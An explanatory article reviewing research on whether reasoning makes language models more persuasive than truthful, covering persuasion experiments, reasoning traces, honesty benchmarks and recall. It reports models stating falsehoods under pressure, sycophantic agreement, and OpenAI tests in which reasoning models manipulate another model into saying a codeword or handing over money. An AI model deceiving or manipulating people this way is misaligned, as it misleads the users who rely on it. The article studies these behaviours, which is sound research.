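# Does better reasoning make AI models persuasive faster than it makes them truthful?

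## What reasoning, persuasiveness and truthfulness mean here

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Since 2024 developers have trained the leading models to work through a problem in writing before they answer, which has made them far better at mathematics and programming. Working through a problem this way might also help a model argue, and an argument can persuade people without being correct. This matters because, as Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, an unreliable system can do harm only if people believe it or act on its advice.

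### Chain of thought, reasoning training and thinking mode

The chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. In the notation of Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, a model $M$ takes a question $x$ and some context $C$ and returns a thought $T$ and an answer $A$:

$$(T, A) = M(x, C)$$

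The model reads everything it has written so far before it writes more, so $T$ can change $A$. For example, a model that has written out the multiplication of two numbers no longer has to guess their product. The simplest way to get a chain of thought is to add a phrase such as "Let's think step by step" to the question.

Reasoning training teaches a model to use a long chain of thought well. It relies mostly on reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts, a scoring rule rewards some of them, and the training program makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. The usual variety is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as training on tasks whose outcome can be checked, such as mathematics problems.

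The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each training question its first model, R1-Zero, wrote 16 attempts. A simple program gave each attempt a reward $r_i$ for a correct final answer (and for the right layout), and the training then scored the attempt against the whole group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

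If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and only correctness counts, the mean is 0.25. Each correct attempt then scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes correct attempts more probable and wrong ones less probable.

Nobody graded the steps in between. R1-Zero still began to write longer chains of thought, check its own work and try other approaches, and its score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This process rewards a chain of thought when the final answer matches the key, even if a reader would find the reasoning clumsy or unconvincing. R1-Zero's chains of thought were in fact hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

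Some models can answer with or without this step. A marker in the prompt turns their thinking mode on or off without changing the model (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*). With thinking on, the model produces a record of its chain of thought, called the reasoning trace, which an operator can show to the reader, summarise or hide.

### One quiz question, with thinking off and on

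In an invented example, an experimenter gives a model the quiz question "Which planet has the hottest surface?" with the options A, Venus; B, Earth; C, Mars; and D, Mercury. The right answer is A. Venus is farther from the Sun than Mercury, but its thick carbon dioxide atmosphere keeps its surface at about 465 °C. The experimenter tells the model to argue for D.

With thinking off, the model starts writing its message immediately. It might write that Mercury has the hottest surface and is the closest planet to the Sun. With thinking on, it first writes a chain of thought, where it might note that the textbook answer is Venus, that the listener (the person or model it has to convince) will probably bring up Venus's atmosphere, and that the case for Mercury therefore needs numbers. The finished message makes the same two claims about Mercury. It adds that Mercury gets more than three times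 as much sunlight per square metre as Venus, that Venus's clouds reflect about three quarters of the sunlight that reaches them, and that Mercury's day side reaches 430 °C. The supporting points are all true, but the conclusion that Mercury has the hottest surface is false.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, ran this kind of test on a large scale. They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, always put the right answer under A, and had one model argue for D to another model that had first answered correctly. They told the persuader to treat the wrong answer as completely true. When the persuader's thinking was on, the listener saw only the finished message in one version of the test, and saw the reasoning trace as well in the other. In the Venus example, seeing the trace would make quite a difference, because the persuader admits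 there that the textbook answer is A.

### Measuring persuasion

Researchers who study human listeners usually ask for a number before and after. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, had people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk with a model, and rate it again. The persuasive effect is the change, with its sign set so that movement towards the persuader's side counts as positive:

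$$\text{persuasive effect} = s\,(b_{\text{post}} - b_{\text{pre}})$$

Here $s$ is 1 if the model argues for the statement and −1 if it argues against. If a listener rates "Mercury has the hottest surface" 20 before the conversation and 45 afterward, they have moved 25 points. People's ratings also drift for no particular reason, so a careful study adds a control group. The control group in Moore and colleagues' study rated one statement and then chatted about something else, such as whether dogs are better than cats.

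The persuasion rate counts switches instead. Zhao and colleagues define it as the share of cases in which the listener ends up choosing the persuader's answer:

$$\text{persuasion rate} = \frac{k}{n}$$

In $k$ of the $n$ cases, the listener ends up choosing the answer the persuader argued for (D in the example). Cases where the listener keeps their original answer or switches to B or C don't count toward $k$.

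The listener who went from 20 to 45 adds 25 points to the average persuasive effect but may add nothing to the persuasion rate, since that listener could still pick Venus. Jones and colleagues recorded both measures. In their first experiment, students discussed quiz questions with a model that had been right in either all four earlier conversations or only half of them. The better record added about 14 points on the measure of confidence (p = 0.026), but its effect on how often the model persuaded the student was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). Results on one measure therefore can't simply be substituted for results on the other.

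### Accuracy, truthfulness and honesty

Factual accuracy is how correct a model's checkable claims are, expressed as a share of correct claims or as an average rating. Information density is the number of checkable claims. Of the two messages about Mercury, the thinking model's scores higher on both measures, even though it argues more effectively for the same wrong answer. The short message makes two claims, one of them false, so its accuracy is 50%. The thinking model's longer message makes five claims, one of them false, so its accuracy is 80%.

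Truthfulness is the tendency to assert only what is true. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, set it beside two related properties, and their definitions make the relation exact. For every statement $S$:

- a truthful system states $S$ only if $S$ is true;
- an honest system states $S$ only if it believes $S$;
- an undeluded system believes $S$ only if $S$ is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded is truthful, because it states only what it believes and believes only what is true. A system with only one of these properties may state falsehoods. Evans and colleagues note that a system that has no beliefs and never says anything meets all three definitions, so they are useful only for a system that also tries to be informative.

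Suppose an early version of the quiz model believes that Mercury is the hottest planet. Asked which planet is hottest, it answers D. That answer is honest but false. It is a hallucination, meaning a false statement that a model presents as fact when nobody has asked it to deceive. After more training, the model knows that Venus is the hottest and answers A, so its accuracy has improved. Then a museum asks it to confirm the slogan "Mercury, the hottest planet" for a leaflet that has already gone to print, and the model confirms it. The early version would have done the same in good faith, but the later version is lying because it knows the slogan is false. The model has become more knowledgeable and less honest, although visitors would read the same false sentence either way.

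*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy and honesty separately in 27 AI models. The researchers first pressured each model to say something false about a fact. They then asked about the same fact several times in neutral terms and took a consistent answer as the model's belief. A model was accurate if its belief matched the facts, and honest if its statement under pressure matched its belief. Accuracy rose strongly with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). This shows that accuracy can increase without honesty increasing too, but because the models also differed in size, training data and much else, it doesn't show how reasoning affects either one.

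Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, varied reasoning itself. They gave models everyday dilemmas in which being honest means losing something, such as missing out on a raise by telling a manager that a colleague did the analysis. Models that had to deliberate before answering recommended the honest option more often than models that had to answer at once, and longer deliberation generally helped more. Earlier studies had found that people, by contrast, were less honest when they had time to think. These dilemmas have no hidden fact to get right, so the models became more honest without becoming more accurate. However, the experiment measured which option a model recommends, not whether the model itself would lie.

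Ren and colleagues distinguish a model's capabilities, what it can do, from its propensities, what it tends to do. This distinction affects how much we can learn about truthfulness from persuasion tests. A model that argues for D because an experimenter told it to has displayed a capability, but that is little evidence of whether it would mislead anyone unprompted.

### Two opposing expectations

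The best-known support for the idea that reasoning should improve persuasion more than accuracy comes from psychology. In *Why do humans reason?*, Mercier and Sperber (2011) proposed that human reasoning evolved mainly for argument, to produce reasons that convince others and to evaluate the reasons others give. If reasoning evolved to convince others, we should expect it to show confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence on one's own side. In Mercier and Sperber's view, skilled arguers look for support for their opinions rather than for the truth.

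If models resemble people in this respect, practice in finding and ordering the steps of an argument will help D as much as A. But accuracy is also limited by what a model knows, in a way that argument isn't. A model can't work out the temperature of Venus if it never learned anything from which to infer it, however long it deliberates. The survey by Wang and colleagues cites several studies in which reasoning models hallucinated more than other models on tests of factual recall, and it warns that their errors look more credible because the text around them is better organised. The appearance of reasoning may also persuade listeners. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), models gave way to a challenger more often when the challenge contained more reasoning, even if that reasoning was flawed. The listeners in those experiments were models, and people may be harder to persuade.

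There is also reason to expect reasoning to improve accuracy at least as much as persuasiveness. A chain of thought can let a model catch its own mistakes. When asked for the hottest planet, it may start with Mercury because it is closest to the Sun, then consider Venus's atmosphere and change its answer. True conclusions should also be easier to argue for, because they have more evidence behind them and less to explain away. Mercier and Sperber also argue that people need some skill in telling good arguments from bad, because listeners would stop listening if speakers could mislead them at will. They point to the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. People working alone solve it about 10% of the time, while groups that discussed it reached 80%. Transcripts show that most members changed their minds only after someone had thoroughly convinced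 them that their first answer was wrong.

How far that result carries over depends on whether the listener can check the argument. In the selection task, the listener has all the information needed, and anyone who follows a correct explanation can verify it. The Venus question depends on a measurement that the listener either knows or has to take on trust, so truth should have a smaller advantage there. The evolutionary theory also applies to models only by analogy. R1-Zero learned to reason by getting answers right with nobody to convince, which is close to the opposite of the history Mercier and Sperber describe.

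The two expectations can be tested against each other by measuring the truth advantage, which is a model's persuasive effect when it argues for true claims minus its effect when it argues for false ones. If any conclusion can be argued for equally well, better reasoning should raise both effects and leave the truth advantage about the same. If there are better arguments for true claims than for false ones, the truth advantage should grow.

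### Four ways to vary reasoning

Experimenters can change how much a model reasons in four ways, and each changes something else along with it.

- They can switch thinking mode on and off in a single model. The finished message may change in length and style as well, which can affect persuasion by itself, and "off" seldom removes all reasoning.
- They can prompt for step-by-step reasoning, as Yuan and colleagues did. This works on almost any model, but the instruction also alters the prompt, and a model without reasoning training may gain less from thinking aloud.
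- They can compare a model before and after reasoning training. Other post-training (everything that happens after a model has learned to predict text) often comes in the same package: between R1-Zero and the finished R1, DeepSeek added examples of good writing and a reward for replies that a judging model preferred.
- They can compare successive models from one developer or several. Size, knowledge, training data and conversational style may then all change at once.

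Only the first two hold the model fixed, so they are better evidence about reasoning itself. They can still understate the effect of reasoning training. That training may make a model argue and answer better even with thinking switched off, and comparing the model with thinking on and off misses that gain.

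## Testing whether reasoning makes a model more persuasive

The most direct way to test whether reasoning makes a model more persuasive is to switch its thinking on and off. Zhao and colleagues did this with three models: Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, Qwen3-32B from Alibaba and Hunyuan-7B, a small model from Tencent. They added four models that each have a single mode, for a total of ten persuaders, and set them against one another in pairs on almost 10,000 MMLU questions.

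The quiz measures only how often a model persuades a listener to give up a right answer, so a higher persuasion rate means more new mistakes. It doesn't measure whether thinking also helps a model talk a listener out of a mistake.

### Hidden and visible reasoning

When the listener saw only the finished message, turning on the persuader's thinking lowered the persuasion rate by 8.7 points for Gemini and 2.4 for Qwen, and raised it by 1.7 for Hunyuan, an average drop of about 3 points. The model, the questions and the target answers stayed the same, so this comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of reasoning. It provides no evidence that models write more persuasive messages after thinking. Zhao and colleagues suggest that conflicting points from the chain of thought may end up in the message. For example, a model whose reasoning brought up Venus's atmosphere might mention it in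 the message, which would remind the listener of it.

The persuader may have little to think about in this set-up, though, because it writes a single message to a listener it knows nothing about. Thinking might help more in a conversation where the listener raised objections.

Showing the listener the reasoning trace as well raised the persuasion rate by an average of 21 points. This is surprising, since the persuader may well say in its trace that its answer is wrong. But the persuader reasons in both versions and only the listener's access to the trace changes, so this comparison doesn't test the effect of reasoning itself. Zhao and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes a model more persuasive, but on the quiz questions that holds only when the model shares its trace, and many commercial systems don't show the raw trace to anyone.

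Thinking had a more consistent effect on listeners than on persuaders. Listeners with thinking on gave in less often, by an average of 3.4 points when they saw only the message and 10.4 points when they also saw the trace. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt of a model without a thinking mode also helped it resist, but less. Less capable listeners gave in more often to almost every persuader, whereas using a more capable persuader changed little.

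### What the trace contributes

To find out why the trace persuades, Zhao and colleagues replaced it with other text and kept the finished message the same. They used one pair of small models, with Hunyuan-7B as the persuader and Qwen2.5-7B as the listener. Most of the substitutes matched the original trace's length in tokens (words or parts of words).

| What the listener saw in addition to the message | Persuasion rate |
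|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own trace | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random tokens of the same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Gemini's trace for the same question | 32.4% |

The real trace added 19.5 points and the padding added 16.0, so about four fifths of the gain came from text with no content. Repeating the conclusion worked better than the real trace.

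Zhao and colleagues then varied the length of the substitutes from 20 to 1,000 tokens. As the substitutes got longer, the persuasion rate rose from 47.0% to 67.8% with padding, from 54.7% to 66.2% with random tokens, and from 62.3% to 77.1% with the repeated conclusion. At 20 tokens, the repeated conclusion already added 16 points, while padding added almost nothing. Length and repeating the conclusion therefore each raise the persuasion rate.

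Another control fixed the total length at 362 tokens, the average for a real trace, and varied how many times the conclusion appeared among the padding. Including the conclusion once gave about 73%, and repeating it ten times did not raise that figure. Placing it at the beginning, middle or end also made little difference.

The content of the trace still matters, because adding Gemini's trace lowered the rate to 14 points below the level with no trace. Zhao and colleagues attribute this drop to flawed or contradictory reasoning. Another possibility is that Gemini, a stronger model than Hunyuan, produces traces that more often contain the right answer, in which case the listener would be responding sensibly to good information.

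The researchers also looked at which words the listener relied on. When a language model produces a token, it gives each earlier token a weight, called attention. In a case study of the final layer of Qwen2.5-7B, each token of the conclusion received 0.63% of the attention and each token of the explanation 0.03%. When the researchers hid the conclusion from the model, it went back to its original answer. This fits the idea that the listener relies mostly on the conclusion, but the evidence is weak because hiding the conclusion can also hide the letter of the answer the persuader is arguing for.

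The length effect is strong in this pair of models, but it may not carry over to better listeners. The listener was a small model, with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and it had to reply with a single letter. The wrong answer was also always option D. As a check, Zhao and colleagues reversed the positions, and the differences between models kept their pattern but the absolute rates changed.

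### Rebuttals with more and less reasoning

In *Challenging the Evaluator*, the experimenters had eight models answer questions from five collections, with their reasoning written out, and looked for questions on which two models disagreed. They then showed one model the other's answer as if it were a challenge from a user. In roughly half of these pairs, the challenged model had been right and the challenge was wrong, even though no model had been told to argue for something false.

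The challenge included all of the other model's reasoning, half of it, or just the answer. In another version, the supposed user wrote only "The answer should be C", or whichever letter applied. The table shows the share of cases where the challenged model switched to the new answer.

| Form of the challenge | All cases | Challenge right | Challenge wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 24.1% | 31.7% | 16.4% |
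| Half of the reasoning | 43.3% | 51.9% | 34.3% |
| All of the reasoning | 56.1% | 66.4% | 45.2% |
| "The answer should be …" | 84.5% | 92.9% | 75.7% |

Challenges that included full reasoning won more agreement than those that gave only an answer, by about 35 points when the challenge was right and 29 when it was wrong. Reasoning therefore helped wrong answers nearly as much as right ones. Right challenges' lead over wrong ones still grew somewhat, from about 15 points to 21, as we'd expect if true answers have somewhat better arguments.

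These experiments vary how much reasoning the listener reads, not whether the persuader reasoned, and challenges with more reasoning are also longer. To check whether quality matters too, the experimenters had Gemini 2.5 Flash grade both arguments in 319 of the full-reasoning cases on a 25-point scale. On average, the challenge's reasoning scored 0.89 points higher than the original's when the challenge succeeded and 2.58 points lower when it failed. So models did respond to quality, although the scores overlapped a great deal.

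The last row of the table is hard to explain in terms of reasoning, because a flat assertion in a casual tone beat a complete argument by 28 points. The likely explanation is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. When the experimenters instead asked the model to choose between the two arguments side by side, it picked the challenger only 43.6% of the time, and it distinguished right challenges from wrong ones better than in any of the conversations. A model listener's response depends heavily on who seems to be speaking, so it may be a poor substitute for a person's.

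### AI against expert human persuaders

The largest recent experiments on people compare AI with human persuaders, or one model with another, rather than the same model with and without thinking. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. In the first three, listeners rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model without knowing which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

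The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI persuaders were six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, instructed to persuade by providing information.

| Human persuaders | Their persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
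|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of these debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI moved listeners by about 13 points on average. None of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as AI's. The coaching let debaters practise against the AI, review how far they had moved each listener, and see what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards, they made about 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5).

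AI models lost their persuasive advantage over coached human debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues limited them to human speed and message length. Normally a model replied within a second and wrote 294 words, whereas a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. The researchers made the models wait about 92 seconds and write about 55 words. The models' persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, leaving a difference of 0.0 between them and the coached debaters (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

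Hackenburg and colleagues think AI's advantage comes from how much information it can fit into a conversation. The restricted models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, and the unrestricted ones made 37. Across 13 groups of persuaders, human and AI, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Listeners also gave the restricted models lower ratings for the strength of their arguments and for how much they taught, while ratings for feeling understood fell only about half as much.

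However, the restriction changed speed and length together, so we can't tell which of them mattered. The number of claims also doesn't fully explain persuasiveness. The coached debaters gained 1.6 claims, or 54%, which implies that they made fewer than five per conversation. The restricted models made more than twice as many but were no more persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to check the claims against web searches and found that accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. Listeners were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether the listener felt lied to (a correlation of 0.05). So if better reasoning helps a model produce more claims, it could make the model more persuasive whether or not it also makes the claims more accurate.

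Hackenburg and colleagues varied who did the persuading and how fast, but not how much the models reasoned, so their study doesn't test whether reasoning makes a model more persuasive. A reply that arrives within a second leaves little time for a long chain of thought, so thinking before each message probably contributed little to the models' lead over the debaters. Earlier reasoning training could still have contributed.

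The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting listeners donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser. Compared with the control group, the model raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. Both effects had disappeared when the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later. The changes in political attitudes also faded. Among listeners who answered a follow-up survey after 5 to 10 months, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4.

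### A reasoning model that doesn't ask questions

Reasoning might help a persuader work out what a particular listener knows and wants. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested this with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. Theory of mind is the ability to understand people's actions in terms of their beliefs and desires. Planning with it means working out how to change those beliefs so that people make a particular choice.

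They built a game in which a persuader tries to get a listener to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as AI safety, the speed of AI development and public trust in AI. The persuader knows all nine effects and the listener knows only five. Two particular facts will make the persuader's proposal look best to the listener, but a listener who learns everything will prefer a different one. The persuader therefore has to choose what to reveal. In the "revealed" version, the persuader can see what the listener knows and values. In the "hidden" version, it has to ask or guess.

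In the first experiment, the listener was a computer program that always chose the best proposal given the information it had. In the second, the listeners were people playing a role with assigned values, and in the third, they were people deciding by their own values.

| Listener | Version | o3 succeeded | Human persuaders succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational program | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Rational program | Revealed | 65% | 22% |
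| People with assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| People with assigned values | Revealed | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| People with their own values | Revealed | 94% | 54% |

Against the program, o3 did no better than chance when it had to find out the listener's views for itself. It disclosed 5.3 facts per game, compared with 2.5 for people, and tended not to ask enough questions first. The same habit worked quite well when the listener was a person. In the hidden version with assigned values, o3 asked about the listener's knowledge or preferences less than once every two games and still won half its games.

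Human listeners were more cooperative than the program, not simply more gullible. They volunteered what they wanted to know, and when two options looked equally good to them, they may have been willing to take the persuader's side, whereas the program always kept its first choice in a tie. Moore and colleagues also calculated what the program would have chosen after reading the conversations with role-playing listeners, and those listeners almost never chose worse.

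Some of these differences are based on few games. With human listeners, o3's lead was statistically significant only in the revealed version, and its 94% comes from 18 games. Moore and colleagues excluded about 60% of games with human listeners, mostly because the listener's initial choice didn't match their assigned or stated values.

The experiments show that a reasoning model can persuade people without working out what they think, at least in this game. They can't show how much its reasoning contributed, because no model without reasoning training played. Like the debaters, the AI persuader supplied more information than its human rivals, which may be enough to explain its success with people.

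### Reasoning models against other models

OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), a safety report published with the o1 model, compares the company's first reasoning models with GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, on four tests of persuasion. In one of the two tests that used human judges, people read opinions from an internet forum whose users invite others to change their minds, and rated replies written by models and by forum members. GPT-4o, o1 and two smaller or earlier reasoning models did about equally well. A reply from any of them had an 80–90% chance of scoring above a randomly chosen human reply.

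In the other, people saw two short political posts by different models and picked the more persuasive one. The o1 model won 47.1% of its comparisons with GPT-4o. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, which covers a later and smaller reasoning model, reports a 53.3% win rate for o1, while o3-mini lost to GPT-4o. OpenAI used whichever version of GPT-4o was current, so the opponent may have changed between the two reports. The shift from just below 50% to just above it suggests that o1 and GPT-4o differed little in persuasiveness.

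The reasoning models did better in games against another model. In one game, the persuader tries to make GPT-4o say a secret codeword without arousing its suspicion. OpenAI reported that the o1 models succeeded about 20% more often than GPT-4o did as the persuader, and later that o3-mini succeeded 73% of the time before safety training. In another game, the persuader plays a con artist trying to get money from GPT-4o, which is looking after a fictional $100. The o1 model received a payment in 27% of conversations. Before safety training, o3-mini received one in 79%, but it collected only 9% of the money available.

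So the early reasoning models were better at manipulating a model in a game but not at writing text that people found persuasive. These results are old, and they're weak evidence about the effect of reasoning. The models differed in more than their reasoning training. OpenAI had updated GPT-4o with more data on what users prefer, which might well have improved its political posts. The human judges also rated how persuasive a text seemed, and nobody measured whether it changed their minds.

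In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) measured changes in attitude toward a $15 minimum wage and lower college fees for illegal immigrants in the United States, with 19,145 participants and seven newer models. They counted how many more people took the model's side after a conversation than in a comparison group. In their first experiment, in August 2025, models moved 20.3% of people on immigration, compared with 13.5% for a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. The conversations were much longer than the video, with a median of 614 words from the chatbot, so this doesn't show that the models were more persuasive per word.

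A second experiment, in November 2025, compared four models, each arguing against the participant's existing view. In half of the conversations, the model was simply told to persuade. In the other half, it was told to provide information, the instruction that had worked best in earlier research by Hackenburg's group.

| Model | Plain instruction (points) | Information instruction (points) | Both together (points) |
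|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 11.8 |

Grok 4 finished last overall, even though its developer, xAI, had reported a score of 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of expert knowledge and reasoning. That was about twice o3's score. A high score on a reasoning test evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will be persuasive.

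The ranking also depends on the instruction. GPT-5 was the most persuasive of the four with the plain instruction and the least persuasive with the information instruction, a difference of 9.4 points. The overall gap between Claude and Grok was only 6.9 points. The estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of 2 to 5 points, but the prompt seems to matter at least as much as the choice of model. This makes it hard to attribute any difference between models to reasoning. Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. Their experiments show that these models outperform campaign videos, but don't separate the effect of capability from that of other differences between companies' models.

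Chen and colleagues' findings also cast some doubt on the idea that information persuades people. They had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies. Conversations with more named sources and figures changed attitudes no more than others, whereas those in which the model urged the participant to act, for example by signing a petition, changed them most. The strategies weren't assigned at random, so a model may have suggested a petition to people it had already convinced. The result for sources and figures doesn't directly contradict what Hackenburg and colleagues found, because a conversation can contain many claims without citing many sources, but it is a reason to be cautious about treating the number of facts as the cause of persuasion.

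### Training on persuasion itself

Reasoning training is only one part of post-training, and other parts can change how persuasive a model is. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, in three stages unrelated to reasoning. They first trained it on conspiracy websites, because it otherwise refused to write persuasive text, and then to imitate persuasive arguments. Finally, they used preference optimisation, showing it pairs of arguments for the same claim and training it to favour the one that had persuaded readers more.

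The researchers assigned 835 Americans to read texts from the model at one of these stages, from GPT-4, or from a neutral source. Each person read about ten political questions and marked their position on each before and after reading. The average shift, on the study's own scale, was 0.10 for the model trained only on conspiracy texts and 0.18 after training on persuasive arguments. That difference is about 0.3 standard deviations (p = 0.006). Preference optimisation raised the shift only to 0.19, perhaps because it used the same collection of arguments. GPT-4 was no more persuasive than the neutral source, with a shift of 0.05 compared with 0.06.

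Dalmiere and colleagues didn't preregister the study, and the effect of training varied with people's initial attitudes, which violated an assumption of their main analysis, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain. But persuasiveness increased after training on persuasive arguments, without any reasoning training. If a new model is more persuasive than its predecessor, the cause may therefore be some part of its post-training other than reasoning training.

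## Testing whether reasoning makes a model more accurate

How much reasoning improves a model's accuracy depends on the question. If someone gives a model the distances of Mercury and Venus from the Sun, it can work out how much more sunlight Mercury gets. It can't work out when a spacecraft first sent data from the surface of Venus, and has to remember that it was 1970. If someone asks for the temperature at a particular spot on Venus yesterday, it should decline to answer, because nobody measured it.

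For the sunlight question, a chain of thought lets the model write out the calculation instead of guessing the result. Sunlight weakens with the square of distance, so with distances of 58 and 108 million kilometres the answer is $(108/58)^2 \approx 3.5$. The 1970 question has no steps to work through, so a chain of thought can only help the model retrieve something already stored. For yesterday's temperature, reasoning could help or hurt. It might lead the model to the conclusion that no such measurement exists, or to a plausible estimate presented as fact.

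### Answers a model can work out

Reasoning helps most in mathematics and logic, but the measured gain depends heavily on the comparison. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, gave 29 downloadable models questions from GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and BIG-Bench Hard (logic and language). Each model answered every question in three ways:

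- With a chain of thought, after the instruction to think step by step.
- With a requested answer, where the prompt asked for the final answer and no working.
- With a forced answer, where the researchers wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and stopped it after at most 16 more tokens. That left no room for reasoning.

The models often showed working when asked not to. On the two mathematics collections, 43% of requested answers ran past 16 tokens, and roughly two thirds of those contained a real step of reasoning. On MATH-500, the long answers were correct 38.0% of the time. On the same questions, forced answers were correct 17.7% of the time and answers with a chain of thought 46.9%. Even when the prompt forbade working "under any circumstances", the models answered at length a third of the time.

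A model that already reasons in the comparison condition has less to gain from added reasoning. The most accurate model in the study was Qwen4-Max, a commercial model that the researchers ran with its thinking mode off.

| Questions | Gain over requested answers (points) | Gain over forced answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 2.7 | 16.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 8.0 | 16.2 |
| GSM8K | 1.4 | 6.1 |

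Qwen4-Max gave long answers to 79% of the MATH-500 questions, which explains most of the difference. If long requested answers are about as accurate as those with a chain of thought, and short ones about as accurate as forced answers, then a model with a share $w$ of long answers should show

$$\text{gain over requested} \approx (1-w)\times\text{gain over forced}$$

For Qwen4-Max this gives $0.21 \times 16.0 \approx 3.4$ points, close to the 2.7 that the researchers measured.

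The choice of baseline also changes which models seem to benefit more from reasoning. When Ariel and colleagues compared models in pairs, switching baselines reversed which model gained more in about one pair in five. The advantage of stronger models looks smaller when the baseline uses requested answers than when it uses forced ones. Of 20 published comparisons the researchers checked, 16 had left the models free to write out their reasoning in the "direct" condition.

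Starting a model's reply for it and cutting it short can change how it answers. This problem is becoming hard to avoid, because the current flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reason by default and no longer let the user switch reasoning off. An experimenter who wants a direct answer has to ask for one or start writing it. The persuasion test by Zhao and colleagues also may not have removed reasoning entirely, since a persuader with its thinking off could still reason in the message itself.

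A chain of thought helped much less on HotpotQA, a fourth collection, adding 0.7 points for the median model. Each HotpotQA question requires combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. The prompt included those passages, so the models did not have to recall the facts.

### Answers a model has to recall

Reasoning helps with recall more than one might expect. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) switched reasoning on and off in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, and asked each model 2,000 factual questions without access to search. Half came from SimpleQA Verified, a set of difficult questions with short answers, and half from EntityQuestions, a set of questions built from templates. Each model has the same stored knowledge whether reasoning is on or off.

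The researchers sampled up to 100 answers to each question and estimated pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. A model that gets a question right in 5 of 100 attempts has a pass@1 of 5% but a pass@10 of about 42%. Thinking raised pass@k for every model on both collections, and the gain was often larger at high values of $k$. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, pass@k nearly doubled at some values of $k$. So thinking helped the models produce correct answers that they almost never produced without it. It helped no more on questions labelled as complex than on simple ones, which suggests that the models weren't benefiting from breaking the question into parts.

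To find out why reasoning improved accuracy, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's chain of thought with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length. On SimpleQA Verified, accuracy on a single attempt was 20.6% with thinking off, 26.2% with the repeated phrase and about 28% with real thinking. On EntityQuestions, it was 45.7%, 55.4% and about 57%. Most of the single-attempt gain therefore came from text with no content. This is probably because a model does a fixed amount of computation per token, so extra tokens give it more computation before it answers. On SimpleQA Verified, however, repeating the phrase beyond about 2,000 tokens made the results worse.

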